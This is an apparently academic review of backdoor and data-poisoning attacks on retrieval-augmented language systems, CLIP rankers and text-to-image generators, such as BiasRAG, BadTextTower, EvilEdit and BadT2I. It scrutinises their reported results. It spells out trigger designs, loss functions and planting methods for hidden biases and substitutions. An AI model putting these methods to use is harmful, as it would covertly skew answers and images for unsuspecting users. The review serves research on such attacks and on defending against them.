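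| Question | Similarity to the biased passage | Passage that ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, trigger | 0.7 | biased |
| Target group, no trigger | 0.4 | right |
| Other group, trigger | 0.4 | right |
| Other group, no trigger | 0.1 | right |

The rule works as long as a good passage exists. If the best honest passage scores only 0.35, as might happen with an obscure question, the biased passage also outranks it in the two middle rows. Some of the 0.3 for the group would exist without the training, because a passage about a group already resembles questions about that group. The third objective should reduce this part by pushing untriggered questions away from the biased terms.

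It is unclear whether the training did this for the right questions. Bagwe and colleagues write that the third objective covers untriggered questions about the target group, but their formula sums the loss over questions about the other groups. If they followed the formula, nothing in the training kept the encoder from changing how it handled untriggered questions about the target group. The formula may be a misprint. Their formula for choosing planted passages also appears to contain a mistake, because as printed it would select the least biased wording.

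### From the embedding to the answer

Moving a question towards biased terms may not produce a biased answer, because the collection may hold no suitable text near those terms. More generally, the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) cites several studies in which bias in a model's embeddings was only weakly or inconsistently related to bias in the model's behaviour.

In the second phase, the attacker supplies the missing text by writing passages that suit questions about the group in general, so that a few passages can serve many questions. The attacker searches over possible wordings to find passages that lie close to such questions, read fluently, and lead the language model to use the biased terms.

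The bias of an answer depends on the order of the retrieved passages as well as on which passages are retrieved. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports experiments on political and gender bias with four open language models and no tampering. The bias of the answers was roughly a weighted sum of the bias in the passages at each position, with different weights for different models. If a model's weights for three positions were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a biased passage in first place would skew the answer two and a half times as much as one in third. This approximation predicted the results of new arrangements in 17 of 24 settings. An attacker may therefore benefit from moving a biased passage higher even if it was already in the top five.

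### How far biased wording rose

Bagwe and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write the answers in two tasks. For text generation, the model continued prompts from BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts for studying bias. For question answering, it answered BBQ's questions about social groups, which come with either enough context to settle the answer or too little.

Their attack success rate counts words. They take a list of words associated with the bias and check whether each answer contains at least one of them. The score is

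share of the tampered system's answers with a listed word − share of the untampered system's answers with a listed word.

If 96 of 100 tampered answers contain a listed word, and 6 of 100 untampered ones do, the score is 90 percentage points. An answer with five listed words counts the same as an answer with one.

| Task | Target group, trigger | Other groups, trigger | Target group, no trigger |
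|---|---|---|---|
| Generation (BOLD) | 90.05 | 6.92 | 22.02 |
| Question answering (BBQ) | 75.09 | 12.67 | 15.19 |

The attack clearly distinguished the target group from the others. It also worked on other target groups, raising stereotyped wording by 74.91 points for women, 76.41 for elderly people and 72.03 for African Americans. The size of the effect varied with the language model. In one comparison on BOLD, the rise was 63.92 points with GPT-2, 80.10 with GPT-4 and 84.99 with LLaMA-2. GPT-2 is much the weakest of the three and may have made less use of the passages it received. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures don't show how current ones would respond.

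Subtracting the untampered system's score is sensible because retrieval affects bias even when nobody has interfered. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that adding retrieved text reduced bias overall in tests covering more than 13 types of bias. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that changing irrelevant demographic details made an ordinary retriever return different content in 28.52% of cases. A tester therefore can't conclude that someone has tampered with a system just because it treats two groups differently.

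Some entries in the last column of the results are probably ordinary accuracy rather than rises in biased wording. Bagwe and colleagues abbreviate the measure as an attack success rate but describe it as "clean accuracy", and say that lower is better for the attacker. They also list a value of 87.10 for the untampered system, which would score zero if the measure were a rise over that system. A version of PoisonedRAG, which has no trigger in its original form, scored 13.84 for the target group with the trigger and 87.73 without it. If those scores were rises in biased wording, adding a few stray letters as the trigger would have removed most of the bias.

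For BiasRAG itself, the 22.02% is more plausibly a rise in biased wording than an accuracy, since an accuracy that low would hardly fit with the 83.21% reported for the same attack on the same task. If so, the backdoor increased biased wording about the target group by 22 points even when nobody had used the trigger.

The comparisons with rival attacks are also weak because the adapted versions of PoisonedRAG and TrojanRAG, as the appendix describes them, differ from the originals. The appendix describes PoisonedRAG as an attack on the retriever's training and TrojanRAG as a backdoor in the language model, but the original PoisonedRAG leaves the retriever unchanged and the original TrojanRAG leaves the language model unchanged. The adapted versions raised biased wording for the target group by only 13.84 and 24.60 points in generation, respectively, but these low scores are poor evidence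 of what the originals could do.

### What the tampered encoder adds to planted passages

Bagwe and colleagues ran the attack without each of its two phases in turn, to separate their effects. The scores are for the target group, in percentage points.

| Version | Trigger | No trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passages, original encoder | 59.20 | 49.28 | 9.92 |
| Tampered encoder, no planted passages | 61.29 | 54.14 | 7.15 |
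| Both | 90.05 | 22.02 | 68.03 |

They conclude that the phases amplify each other, but the evidence for this is weak for triggered questions. If the phases succeeded independently on 59.2% and 61.3% of questions, at least one would succeed on 84% (1 − 0.408 × 0.387), which is not far below the 90.05% they measured.

The larger gain is in selectivity. With planted passages alone, biased wording rose almost as much without the trigger as with it, so anyone who asked a few questions about the group might have noticed the bias. Adding the tampered encoder raised the triggered score by 31 points and lowered the untriggered score by 27. An attacker who can only plant text has no obvious way to lower the untriggered score, since an ordinary retriever will return a relevant passage to anyone who asks about its subject.

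The middle row is hard to explain. On untriggered questions, the tampered encoder supposedly raised biased wording by 54 points without planted passages but by only 22 with them. Adding biased text to a collection should not make the answers less biased, so either the versions differed in some other way or the untriggered column again mixes two measures. The selectivity result depends on that column, so it is less certain than the size of the gap suggests. The full attack's strength is also in some doubt, because the discussion of this test gives 93.41% rather than 90.05%, and the separate tests of defences start from 59.20% with no defence in place.

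*Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) describes BRRA, an attack that biases a system without a trigger. According to Tran and colleagues, the attacker works mostly without seeing inside the system and plants plausible biased documents in the collection. The attacker then turns the system's biased answers into new documents and plants those too, so each round of answers can reinforce the next.

BRRA has no trigger, so its effect can appear in an ordinary test. An operator who asked a few questions about the group might notice the bias, as they might if BiasRAG used only its planted passages. BiasRAG's tampered encoder is supposed to hide the bias from such a check.

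### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bagwe and colleagues claim that BiasRAG reaches its 90.05% with "less than 0.6% utility loss". None of the seven comparisons with an untampered system in their tables supports this claim. The first three rows below give top-five retrieval accuracy on questions that should not set off the backdoor. The other rows give the share of the system's outputs that exactly matched the reference answer.

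| Test | Untampered, % | BiasRAG, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, religion | 90.22 | 82.19 | 8.03 |
| Retrieval, race | 92.0 | 85.7 | 6.3 |
| Retrieval, gender | 90.2 | 86.2 | 4.0 |
| Answers, BOLD | 85.43 | 83.21 | 2.22 |
| Answers, BBQ | 78.93 | 71.12 | 7.81 |
| Answers, HolisticBias | 81.02 | 73.73 | 7.29 |
| Answers, TREC Fair 2022 | 79.09 | 70.60 | 8.49 |

The smallest drop is nearly four times the claimed maximum. It is also the hardest to interpret, because BOLD asks for open-ended text, and 85% is a surprisingly high share of such outputs to match a reference word for word. Bagwe and colleagues criticise a simple combination of TrojanRAG and PoisonedRAG for losing 8% of clean accuracy, but their own retriever lost just as much on religion.

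Chance could account for part of these drops. Results varied by several points across the three runs of each experiment. If the reported margins are standard deviations, the drop on BOLD is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points. The drop in retrieval accuracy on religion is about twice its standard error, and the drop on BBQ is nearly three times its standard error. Performance also fell in all seven comparisons, which would be unlikely if the tampering did not reduce it.

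The retrieval test excludes questions meant to trigger the backdoor, so an 8-point drop must come from the encoder handling ordinary questions worse. A developer comparing two encoders on accuracy would probably have rejected this one, unless its advertised speciality made it hard to compare. Not every backdoor lowers scores this much, and Long and colleagues' backdoor lowered them by about one point at most.

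The claim that BiasRAG is undetectable under standard fairness evaluations is also doubtful, because biased wording about the target group rose even without the trigger. Across four target groups and three kinds of biased language, the rise ranged from 7.44 to 33.22 points, with the largest rise in derogatory wording about women. A tester who compared answers about women and men would have a fair chance of seeing a difference that large, even without knowing about the trigger.

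### Word lists and harm to readers

Word lists are an established way to score bias. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* describes the usual version, in which a tester changes only the group named in a prompt and checks whether the answers use the listed words about equally often. The result depends on the list. The stereotype list in Bagwe and colleagues' appendix contains several hundred adjectives, many of them neutral or complimentary, including "honest", "helpful", "punctual", "political" and "religious". The list of derogatory words includes "doctors" and "therapist".

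The main result is hard to understand when the listed words are this common. For biased wording to rise by 90.05 points, the untampered system must have used a listed word in fewer than 10% of its answers. That seems too low for answers about religious groups, which would probably often contain "religious", "political" or another listed adjective. Perhaps the scoring used a shorter list than the one in the appendix.

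One of their own examples shows how the count can go wrong in both directions. They asked for a description of the American comedian and singer Edie Adams. The untampered system named her professions. The tampered one added a sentence that calls her charming and witty and casts her in stereotyped female roles. The answer counts as a success because "charming" and "witty" are on the list. The words that carry the stereotype are not, so the answer would not have counted without the two compliments.

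The score also doesn't account for context. An answer that quotes an insult to condemn it scores the same as one that endorses it, and a mild adjective counts as much as a slur. The attack also uses the list. Its training pulls questions towards biased terms, and its planted passages are written to bring those terms out. A high score therefore shows that the attacker got chosen words into the answers, but not necessarily that the answers became more prejudiced to the same degree.

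*In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023), which examines a different family of tests, argues that researchers need to validate bias measures before relying on them. Validating the word counts used here would mean asking people to read the answers and comparing their judgements with the counts. Bagwe and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation. Such an evaluation could show only that readers recognise the bias. To learn whether the answers harm anyone, researchers would have to test whether people who read them then think differently about the group, or treat its members differently, from people who read the untampered system's answers.

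## Tampered rankers that decide which images people see

One CLIP checkpoint may classify photographs, search for images, reorder results and pick the best of several generated pictures, but people who build backdoors for CLIP have mostly tested them on only one of these jobs. In June 2026, Xiang and colleagues published DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), a framework for measuring what a tampered checkpoint does in the other jobs. They rebuilt five earlier attacks on one version of CLIP, froze each tampered checkpoint, and changed only how a system used it.

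### Five earlier backdoors

Four of the five attacks put the trigger in the image, such as a small patch of pixels. In *BadEncoder* (2021), the attacker adjusts the image encoder until any patched image gets an embedding close to that of a chosen target, such as an aeroplane. *BadEncoder* had no access to CLIP's training data, so it used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The backdoor worked both in classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings and in zero-shot classifiers, which need no training because they compare an image with a description of each class and choose the closest. Both kinds of classifier kept their ordinary accuracy.

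Carlini and Terzis (2022) poisoned the training data instead, pairing patched images with captions about the target. In 2024, two separate groups published attacks called BadCLIP. Liang and colleagues' version shapes the patch so that its embedding matches the meaning of the target text. Bai and colleagues' version needs both a specially trained prompt and a trigger in the image.

The fifth attack puts the trigger in text. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who posts images with false captions online, where a developer may collect them as training data. The attacker contributes between one and 10,000 image-caption pairs and knows nothing about the model. Some captions contain a trigger word or sentence, so that any later query containing it should return images of the attacker's target class.

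A false caption works less well if its background details don't suit the target class. To find those details, Yao and colleagues delete a few words from a caption in every possible way and score each remainder by

similarity to the caption's image − similarity to the class name.

Deleting the boat from the caption "a sailing boat on a lake" might leave a remainder that scores 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, while deleting the lake might leave one that scores 0.28 − 0.27 = 0.01. The lake scores higher, so it is the background, and because a lake is a natural setting for a boat, the caption is suitable. For an attack that needs 30 suitable captions, a collection of a million had too few for more than half the classes in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so a second model writes more. Yao and colleagues report that triggered queries returned a target image first in up to 98.68% of cases.

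### What DIFE fixes before each test

The results of these attacks are hard to compare because success is defined differently for each. DIFE requires the tester to decide five things before measuring anything. The right-hand column gives possible choices for a photo search with a trigger in the query.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| What the system reads from CLIP | The similarity of image and text |
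| How the trigger gets in | The user's typed query |
| What counts as success for the attacker | A target image ranks first |
| Which cases the average covers | 200 queries over 5,000 images |
| What to compare the result with | The same queries without the trigger |

Attacks on classifiers are measured by the share of cases in which the model picks the attacker's class, while attacks on search and reordering are usually measured by the share in which a target image ranks first or in the top five. When there is a reference, DIFE reports the difference from it, which can be negative if the attack makes the target rank lower.

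Some attacks cannot affect some jobs. For instance, a word in a query cannot affect a classifier that reads only images. DIFE marks such a test as not applicable instead of recording a zero, because a zero would suggest that the checkpoint had withstood the attack. The main results cover six tampered checkpoints and six jobs, and half of the 36 entries are not applicable.

### Near 1.0 in one job and 0.0001 in another

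The table gives the results for the five rebuilt attacks as shares between 0 and 1. With ten classes, a classifier unaffected by the trigger would predict the attacker's class for about 0.1 of inputs.

| Attack | Zero-shot classifier | Classifier trained on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 |
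| Contrastive poisoning (Carlini and Terzis) | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | not applicable | 0.0009 |

The first three attacks succeeded almost every time in both kinds of classifier and almost never in retrieval. A developer can therefore learn little about an attack's risk in one task from its results in another. For example, a developer who tested one of these checkpoints only on image search could wrongly conclude that it was safe to use as a classifier.

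Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a system uses the tampered image encoder or bypasses it. That can't be the whole reason, because image-text retrieval and zero-shot classification both embed every picture with the image encoder, and the attacks scored near 1.0 on zero-shot classification.

Part of the reason may be that a zero-shot classifier compares one image with several texts, while a search compares one text with many images. Suppose a patched photograph of a chair has a similarity of 0.30 to "aeroplane" and 0.22 to "chair". The classifier labels it an aeroplane, so the attack succeeds. But if the collection also holds 1,000 genuine photographs of aeroplanes that score 0.33, a search for "aeroplane" ranks the chair 1,001st.

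The meaning of the 0.0001 also depends on whether the searched collection contained any patched images. In the published description of the retrieval test, the trigger can be in either the image or the text, and success can be measured in several ways. The description doesn't specify which trigger location or measure produced the 0.0001, or how an untampered checkpoint scored. The figure may therefore be of little use in judging the threat from an attacker who can upload patched images to the collection, as a seller on a shopping site could.

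### Swapping clean and tampered encoders

CLIP's two encoders have separate weights, so a tester with both a clean and a tampered checkpoint can combine them in four ways. If the attack works with the tampered image encoder regardless of which text encoder is used, the backdoor is in the image encoder. The table below gives the success rates for the four combinations. Its last row is BadTextTower, an attack that Xiang and colleagues built themselves.

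| Attack | Both clean | Only image encoder tampered | Only text encoder tampered | Both tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| BadTextTower | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.9910 | 0.9910 |

DIFE turns each row into a share of the full effect. For the image encoder, the share is

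(only image encoder tampered − both clean) / (both tampered − both clean).

For Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, this comes to (0.9993 − 0.0992) / (0.9994 − 0.0992) = 0.9999, and the same calculation for the text encoder gives 0.0002. The attack aligns image patches with text during training, but the backdoor is almost entirely in the image encoder. DIFE treats a single encoder as the carrier only if its share exceeds 0.70 and is at least 0.20 above the next-largest share. It doesn't calculate shares if the whole effect is below 0.05, because dividing by such a small number would give meaningless results.

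The rule doesn't cover an attacker who puts a working backdoor into each encoder separately. Both shares would then be close to 1 and neither would lead, though a tester would still notice the problem in the four raw numbers. A more serious limitation is that the tester has to know the trigger, so swapping can only locate a backdoor the tester already knows about.

Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP needed a different test because it relies on the trained prompt as well as the trigger. It succeeded every time with both in place, but its success rate fell to about 0.10, the level of chance, with only one of them. Its score of 1.0000 in the classifier trained on image embeddings is therefore puzzling, because that classifier reads only image embeddings and doesn't use a prompt. The score may repeat the result of the attack's own test.

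The result for ToxicTextCLIP is the least certain. Xiang and colleagues conclude that poisoning captions does not by itself give an attacker control of the text encoder, but their copy of the attack barely worked even in its own test, so it is weak evidence about what a successful version would do. A target reached the top five for 7.5% of triggered queries, and for 21.5% in the best of eight variants, whereas Yao and colleagues reported first place for 98.68%. In the strongest variant, adding the trigger to a query made the target slightly less likely to rank first. The copy may have done worse because Xiang and colleagues started from a CLIP model that OpenAI had already trained, while the attack targets CLIP's original training.

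### BadTextTower

None of the rebuilt attacks tampered with the text encoder in a way that carried over to search, so Xiang and colleagues built one that does, called BadTextTower, which changes only the text encoder. In the main experiment, the trigger is a short meaningless string placed before a description of a car, and it is meant to make CLIP treat the description as one of an aeroplane.

The training has three aims:

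- On photographs of aeroplanes, the triggered car description should score higher than the description of any other class.
- Without the trigger, descriptions should keep their embeddings, and CLIP should classify photographs as before.
- The triggered car description should score low on photographs of anything else, and the trigger should have little effect on the descriptions of other classes.

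The first aim includes a loss similar to the one in CareAttack:

max(0, m + cos(triggered car, car) − cos(triggered car, aeroplane)),

where the cosines compare the embeddings of the descriptions. The loss reaches zero once the triggered description lies closer to "aeroplane" than to "car" by the margin m.

The third aim matters because a ranking depends only on differences between scores. If the trigger raised every photograph's score by the same amount, their order would stay the same and the attack would fail.

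Xiang and colleagues gave the tampered CLIP photographs of aeroplanes and ten class descriptions, with the trigger added to the one for cars. CLIP matched 99.1% of the photographs to the triggered description, even though the ordinary description of an aeroplane was among the alternatives. The trigger therefore did more than turn "car" into "aeroplane", since a perfect imitation would only have tied with the genuine description. With aeroplanes still as the target, the result hardly changed when they repeated the training with different random seeds, used a different meaningless string, or replaced the car with a bird or a cat.

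A classifier that read only the image embeddings showed an exposure of 0.0017, which is expected because the attack leaves the image encoder unchanged. A developer who tested the checkpoint only as an image classifier could not have found the backdoor.

The 99.1% score is weaker evidence than it seems that this attack needs a backdoor in the text encoder. In a control experiment, Xiang and colleagues got the same score by training the image encoder towards the same goal and leaving the text encoder unchanged. The two versions differed much more when CLIP reordered a fixed list of images. Adding the trigger raised the share of lists with a target in first place by 96.5 percentage points with the tampered text encoder and by 21.5 points with the tampered image encoder. Changing only three of the text encoder's many blocks of weights raised it by 74.5 points.

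The model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.0%, but the attacker had trained it on the same ten classes, with a loss term that rewarded correct classification. The score doesn't measure whether descriptions of other things, such as furniture, kept their meaning.

### Searching photographs and choosing among generated ones

Xiang and colleagues next tried BadTextTower on four tasks closer to real use. Two used 200 queries about cars and photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. A photograph counted as a target if its caption mentioned an aeroplane. In the other two tasks, CLIP picked one image from a small group. The images came from CIFAR-10 in one task, and in the other an untampered copy of Stable Diffusion had generated them in advance. The last column gives the rise in the share of cases where a target came first.

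| Task | Cases | Candidates in each case | Targets among them | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search COCO | 200 | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 0.525 |
| Reorder a short COCO list | 200 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 0.890 |
| Pick from a CIFAR-10 group | 1,005 | 10 | 2 (20%) | 0.616 |
| Pick from generated images | 500 | 6 | 1 (17%) | 0.752 |

In the COCO search, the share of queries with an aeroplane in the top five rose by 1.000, so it must have gone from 0% to 100%. The share with an aeroplane in first place therefore rose from 0% to 52.5%. For one query about cars, the highest-ranked aeroplane moved from rank 886 to rank 1.

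The older attacks that use image triggers scored exactly 0.000 in both COCO tasks. These scores don't measure the attacks' strength, because the attacks have no trigger that a user could put in a query. The "attacked" query was therefore the same as the ordinary one and returned the same list.

On the generated images, an untampered CLIP chose the target in 24.8% of groups, and BadTextTower chose it in all of them. The rates for some older tampered checkpoints also differed from the clean model's, by up to 13.6 points, even though their triggers were absent. Tampering, or the extra training that comes with it, can evidently shift choices by that much as a side effect, but BadTextTower's rise of 75.2 points is far larger.

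The groups were artificial. Random choice would have picked the target in 16.7% of them, so the clean selector picked aeroplanes more often than chance. If the queries asked for cars, as they did in COCO, many groups probably contained no good picture of a car. In practice, a generator asked for six pictures of a car would normally draw six cars, so a tampered selector would have no aeroplane to choose. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a selector can promote only what is already among the candidates, and that the size of the effect depends on how the candidates are produced.

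An attacker would have more success with a feature that some of the pictures already have, such as a particular make of car. Suppose a generator gives each picture the feature with probability p, independently of the others, and a tampered selector always picks a picture with the feature if there is one. If the selector chooses from six pictures, the user sees the feature with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁶.

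| Share of generated pictures with the feature | Share of users who see it, honest selector with no preference | Share of users who see it, tampered selector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% |

None of the experiments tested a feature of this kind. Such a feature would be harder for CLIP to single out than an aeroplane among cars, so the last column is an upper limit.

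### BadRDM: a tampered retriever that feeds the generator

A ranker can also influence a picture before the generator makes it. Retrieval-augmented diffusion models look up images related to the prompt in a database and use them as examples while removing noise. Because the database supplies some of the visual knowledge, the generator can be smaller and need less compute to train, but its pictures depend on what the retriever finds.

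Fang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*, attack the retrieval step with BadRDM. The attacker plants a small number of images in the database to represent the content they want generated, then trains the retriever with a contrastive loss that makes those images the correct match for any prompt containing the trigger. Prompts without the trigger should still retrieve suitable images. The attacker doesn't alter the generator, which uses the planted images like any other examples.

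The attack works less well when the planted images show the target indistinctly, because the generator then has little to copy, even if the retriever returns those images every time. Fang and colleagues therefore select images that show the target clearly and generate additional ones. They report that the attack strongly influenced the output in two generation tasks without reducing the generator's performance on ordinary prompts.

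Tampering with the retriever probably matters more here than in many attacks on text search. On HotpotQA, an untouched retriever already ranked most of the planted passages in the top five. But if the prompt asks for a boat and the planted images show something unrelated, an untouched retriever is unlikely to return them.

The same mismatch can weaken the attack. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* criticises earlier attacks because the retrieved images conflict with the user's prompt. If the generator also reads the prompt, it receives the word "boat" with pictures of something else, and may draw a mixture. The paper proposes an alternative, JOB, for attackers who cannot see inside the system. They plant a few images of the target class and search for a trigger that works with those images. An operator who has verified the retriever's weights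 could therefore still face an attack through the database.

### Choosing outputs and supplying inputs

BadTextTower and BadRDM both exploit the link between words and images, but they face different limits. A tampered selector can only choose from images the generator has already made, so the attack fails if none of them has the feature the attacker wants. If one does, the user receives exactly that image.

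A tampered retriever can bring in content that the generator would never have drawn for that prompt, because the attacker supplies the examples. But the attacker needs a way to add images to the database, and has less control over the result. The generator turns the examples into a new picture and might reproduce only their style or ignore some of them, so the attack may succeed less often in the finished picture than in retrieval.

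The two attacks also leave different evidence. If a system keeps all six candidates, an investigator can rescore them with a clean copy of CLIP and check whether it picks the same one. With BadRDM, all six candidates may show the attacker's content, so rescoring them would not help. The investigator would instead need a record of which database images the generator received.

A system could be vulnerable to both attacks if it used the same CLIP checkpoint to find examples and to choose among the resulting images. Suppose the tampered retriever raised the share of images with the attacker's feature from 10% to 40%. An honest selector with no preference would show the feature to 40% of users, while a tampered one that picked it whenever it appeared among six candidates would show it to 95%. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested this combination.

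## Image generators tampered with part by part

An attacker who changes the generator itself, rather than a ranker that works alongside it, controls what the generator draws. Researchers first did this in 2022 by altering the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. Later work altered the denoiser, the attention layers inside it, and the small adapters that users download separately.

When such an image generator receives the prompt "a photo of a cool car by a lake", its tokenizer splits the prompt into pieces and looks up a number for each. The text encoder turns the numbers into embeddings, and the denoiser's cross-attention layers multiply each embedding by two matrices to get its key and value. If the user has added a LoRA adapter, such as one for drawing a particular sports car, it changes some of the matrices in the text encoder and the denoiser. An attacker can tamper with any of these parts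 to make the generator draw a cat instead of the car, but each attack requires different access and affects different products.

### The tokenizer, and brands in pictures of food

*BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) attacked image generators at three depths: the tokenizer, the text encoder and the image-generating network. It used the open generators Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF.

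A tokenizer is a lookup table with some rules, so an attacker can tamper with it without training anything. The attacker could make it encode "car" as a brand name followed by "car", and the untouched parts of the generator would then produce an image of that brand's car. Anyone with the original file could easily find the change by comparing the two files.

Vice and colleagues imagine a fast-food company that pays a technology company to add its branding to generated pictures whenever a prompt contains the word "burger". Users would type the trigger themselves, and the provider would do the tampering. To build such backdoors, the researchers collected about 1,400 pictures of branded burgers, soft drinks and coffee.

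They report that the backdoors raised the bias towards the target outputs to more than five times its usual level without making the images less useful. The importance of that increase depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 2% to 10% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold. A biased image can still match the request, as when a prompt for coffee produces a branded cup, whereas a cat in place of a car would not.

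### The text encoder

Struppek and colleagues start with two identical copies of CLIP's text encoder. One, the teacher, keeps its weights. The other, the student, becomes the tampered encoder. Training minimises

d(teacher(ordinary prompt), student(ordinary prompt)) + β · d(teacher(target text), student(triggered prompt)),

averaged over many prompts, where d is the negative cosine similarity and β sets the strength of the backdoor. The first term keeps ordinary embeddings where they were. The second gives a triggered prompt the embedding of the attacker's text. The denoiser needs no change.

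The target text can replace the whole prompt or part of it. Suppose a Cyrillic "o" appears in the word "photo" of the example prompt. In a whole-prompt attack, the teacher receives "a white teapot", whatever the user wrote. In an attribute attack, it receives the user's prompt with only the affected word replaced, as in "a watercolour painting of a cool car by a lake". The image still shows the car and the lake, but in a different style.

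The attacker needs a copy of the encoder and some English text, but no pictures and no access to the victim's generator. A single backdoor took about 100 seconds to train on one graphics processor. The table gives average results for encoders with one whole-prompt backdoor each, used in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The last column shows the share of photographs that the encoder classified correctly when paired with a clean image encoder.

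| Encoder | Triggered prompt, similarity to target | Ordinary prompt, similarity to original embedding | FID | Correct classifications, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8 |
| Retrained without a backdoor | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.1 |
| Retrained with a backdoor | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2 |
| Backdoor, first term left out | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2 |

Retraining on ordinary prompts alone raised FID by 0.63, and retraining with a backdoor raised it by 0.49. The small drop in quality therefore seems to come from the retraining rather than the backdoor. The last row shows that without the first term of the loss function, the encoder is useless for ordinary prompts.

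Struppek and colleagues give no success rate, but they put a trigger into each of 100 captions and used a clean CLIP model to compare the resulting pictures with the attacker's text. The similarity was 0.308, compared with 0.157 for an encoder without a backdoor. Pictures that the clean generator generated directly from the attacker's texts scored 0.303, so the triggered pictures came about as close to the target as the generator could get.

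The attack sometimes left traces of the user's prompt in the picture, especially when the trigger was in an extra keyword at the end. Attribute attacks sometimes failed on celebrities, whose looks the generator did not easily change. The attacker can also produce only what words can describe and the generator can draw.

The same method can remove unwanted content. Struppek and colleagues mapped words for nudity to an empty text, which kept the generator from drawing nudity when a prompt used those words. A prompt about taking a shower could still produce nudity, because the mapping covered only the listed words.

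### The matrices of cross-attention

EvilEdit (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changes how the denoiser uses the text encoder's output, without changing the encoder itself. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as directly editing the projection matrices in the cross-attention layers so that the trigger's projection matches the target's.

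Let W be one of these matrices, c the embedding of the trigger "cool car", and c* the embedding of "cat". The attacker wants a new matrix W′ for which W′c = Wc*. Any part of the picture that attends to "cool car" then receives what "cat" would have supplied. A bare version of the edit is the single-query formula from CareAttack. With r = Wc* − Wc and all embeddings of length 1, it is

ΔW = r cᵀ.

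This bare version also affects ordinary cars. If "car" has a similarity of 0.9 to "cool car", its output moves 90% as far. To hold "car" still, the attacker can add the condition that ΔW times its embedding must be zero. The smallest matrix that meets both conditions is larger than the bare one by a factor of

1/√(1 − s²),

where s is the similarity of the two embeddings. The factor is 2.3 for a similarity of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. A larger change can disturb more of the other words, so a trigger that closely resembles an ordinary phrase makes the edit harder to hide.

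Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared EvilEdit with their own method in *When LoRA Betrays*. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the prompt "a photo of a cool car" produced the attacker's object in 98.3% of pictures. The edit changed 19.2 million weights, about 2% of the denoiser's total, and such edits need neither a large dataset nor full retraining. The CLIPScore for ordinary prompts (the similarity between picture and prompt, multiplied by 100) fell from 33.12 to 28.31.

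That drop is large, but every ordinary picture in the test came from one prompt, "a photo of a car", which is about as close to the trigger as a prompt can be. The result is therefore weak evidence about prompts for boats or faces. Lyu and colleagues may also have tuned EvilEdit less carefully than its inventors would have.

### The denoiser

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, trained backdoors into the denoiser of Stable Diffusion v1.4. The three versions of their method, BadT2I, add a fixed patch to the image, replace an object or impose a style. The main trigger is a zero-width space, which is an invisible character, at the start of the prompt.

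To plant the patch, attackers paste a small image into the upper left corner of training pictures, add the trigger to the captions, and train the denoiser in the usual way. The patch is 128 pixels square, a sixteenth of a 512 by 512 picture. It would be hard to produce this effect by tampering with the text encoder, since no ordinary prompt specifies the exact pixels of one corner.

To replace one object with another, such as a dog with a cat, the attacker first adds noise to a picture of a cat. An untouched copy of the denoiser receives the noisy picture with its true caption, such as "a cat on a sofa", and predicts the noise. The tampered denoiser receives the same picture with the trigger and "a dog on a sofa", and is trained to match that prediction. It therefore learns to treat the trigger plus "dog" as "cat". Adding a style works similarly, except that the untouched copy receives the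 user's caption with the style added.

In all three versions, a second term preserves ordinary output by training the tampered denoiser to predict the same noise as the untouched copy when a prompt lacks the trigger. The attacker must control the denoiser's training but needs little special data. The patch and style versions use general picture-caption pairs, and the object version uses 500 pairs, half for each object. Training the patch version took less than two hours on four graphics processors, and the other two versions took four times as many steps.

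Zhai and colleagues trained separate classifiers to judge whether each picture contained the intended change. They measured FID on 10,000 ordinary captions.

| Change | FID | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.97 | |
| Patch: landscape | 13.00 | 97.8 |
| Patch: drawn face | 13.30 | 88.5 |
| Patch: letter M | 13.44 | 98.8 |
| Object: dog to cat | 12.75 | 65.8 |
| Object: motorbike to bicycle | 12.95 | 73.0 |
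| Style: black-and-white photo | 13.16 | 75.7 |
| Style: watercolour | 13.25 | 60.1 |
| Style: oil painting | 13.16 | 64.9 |

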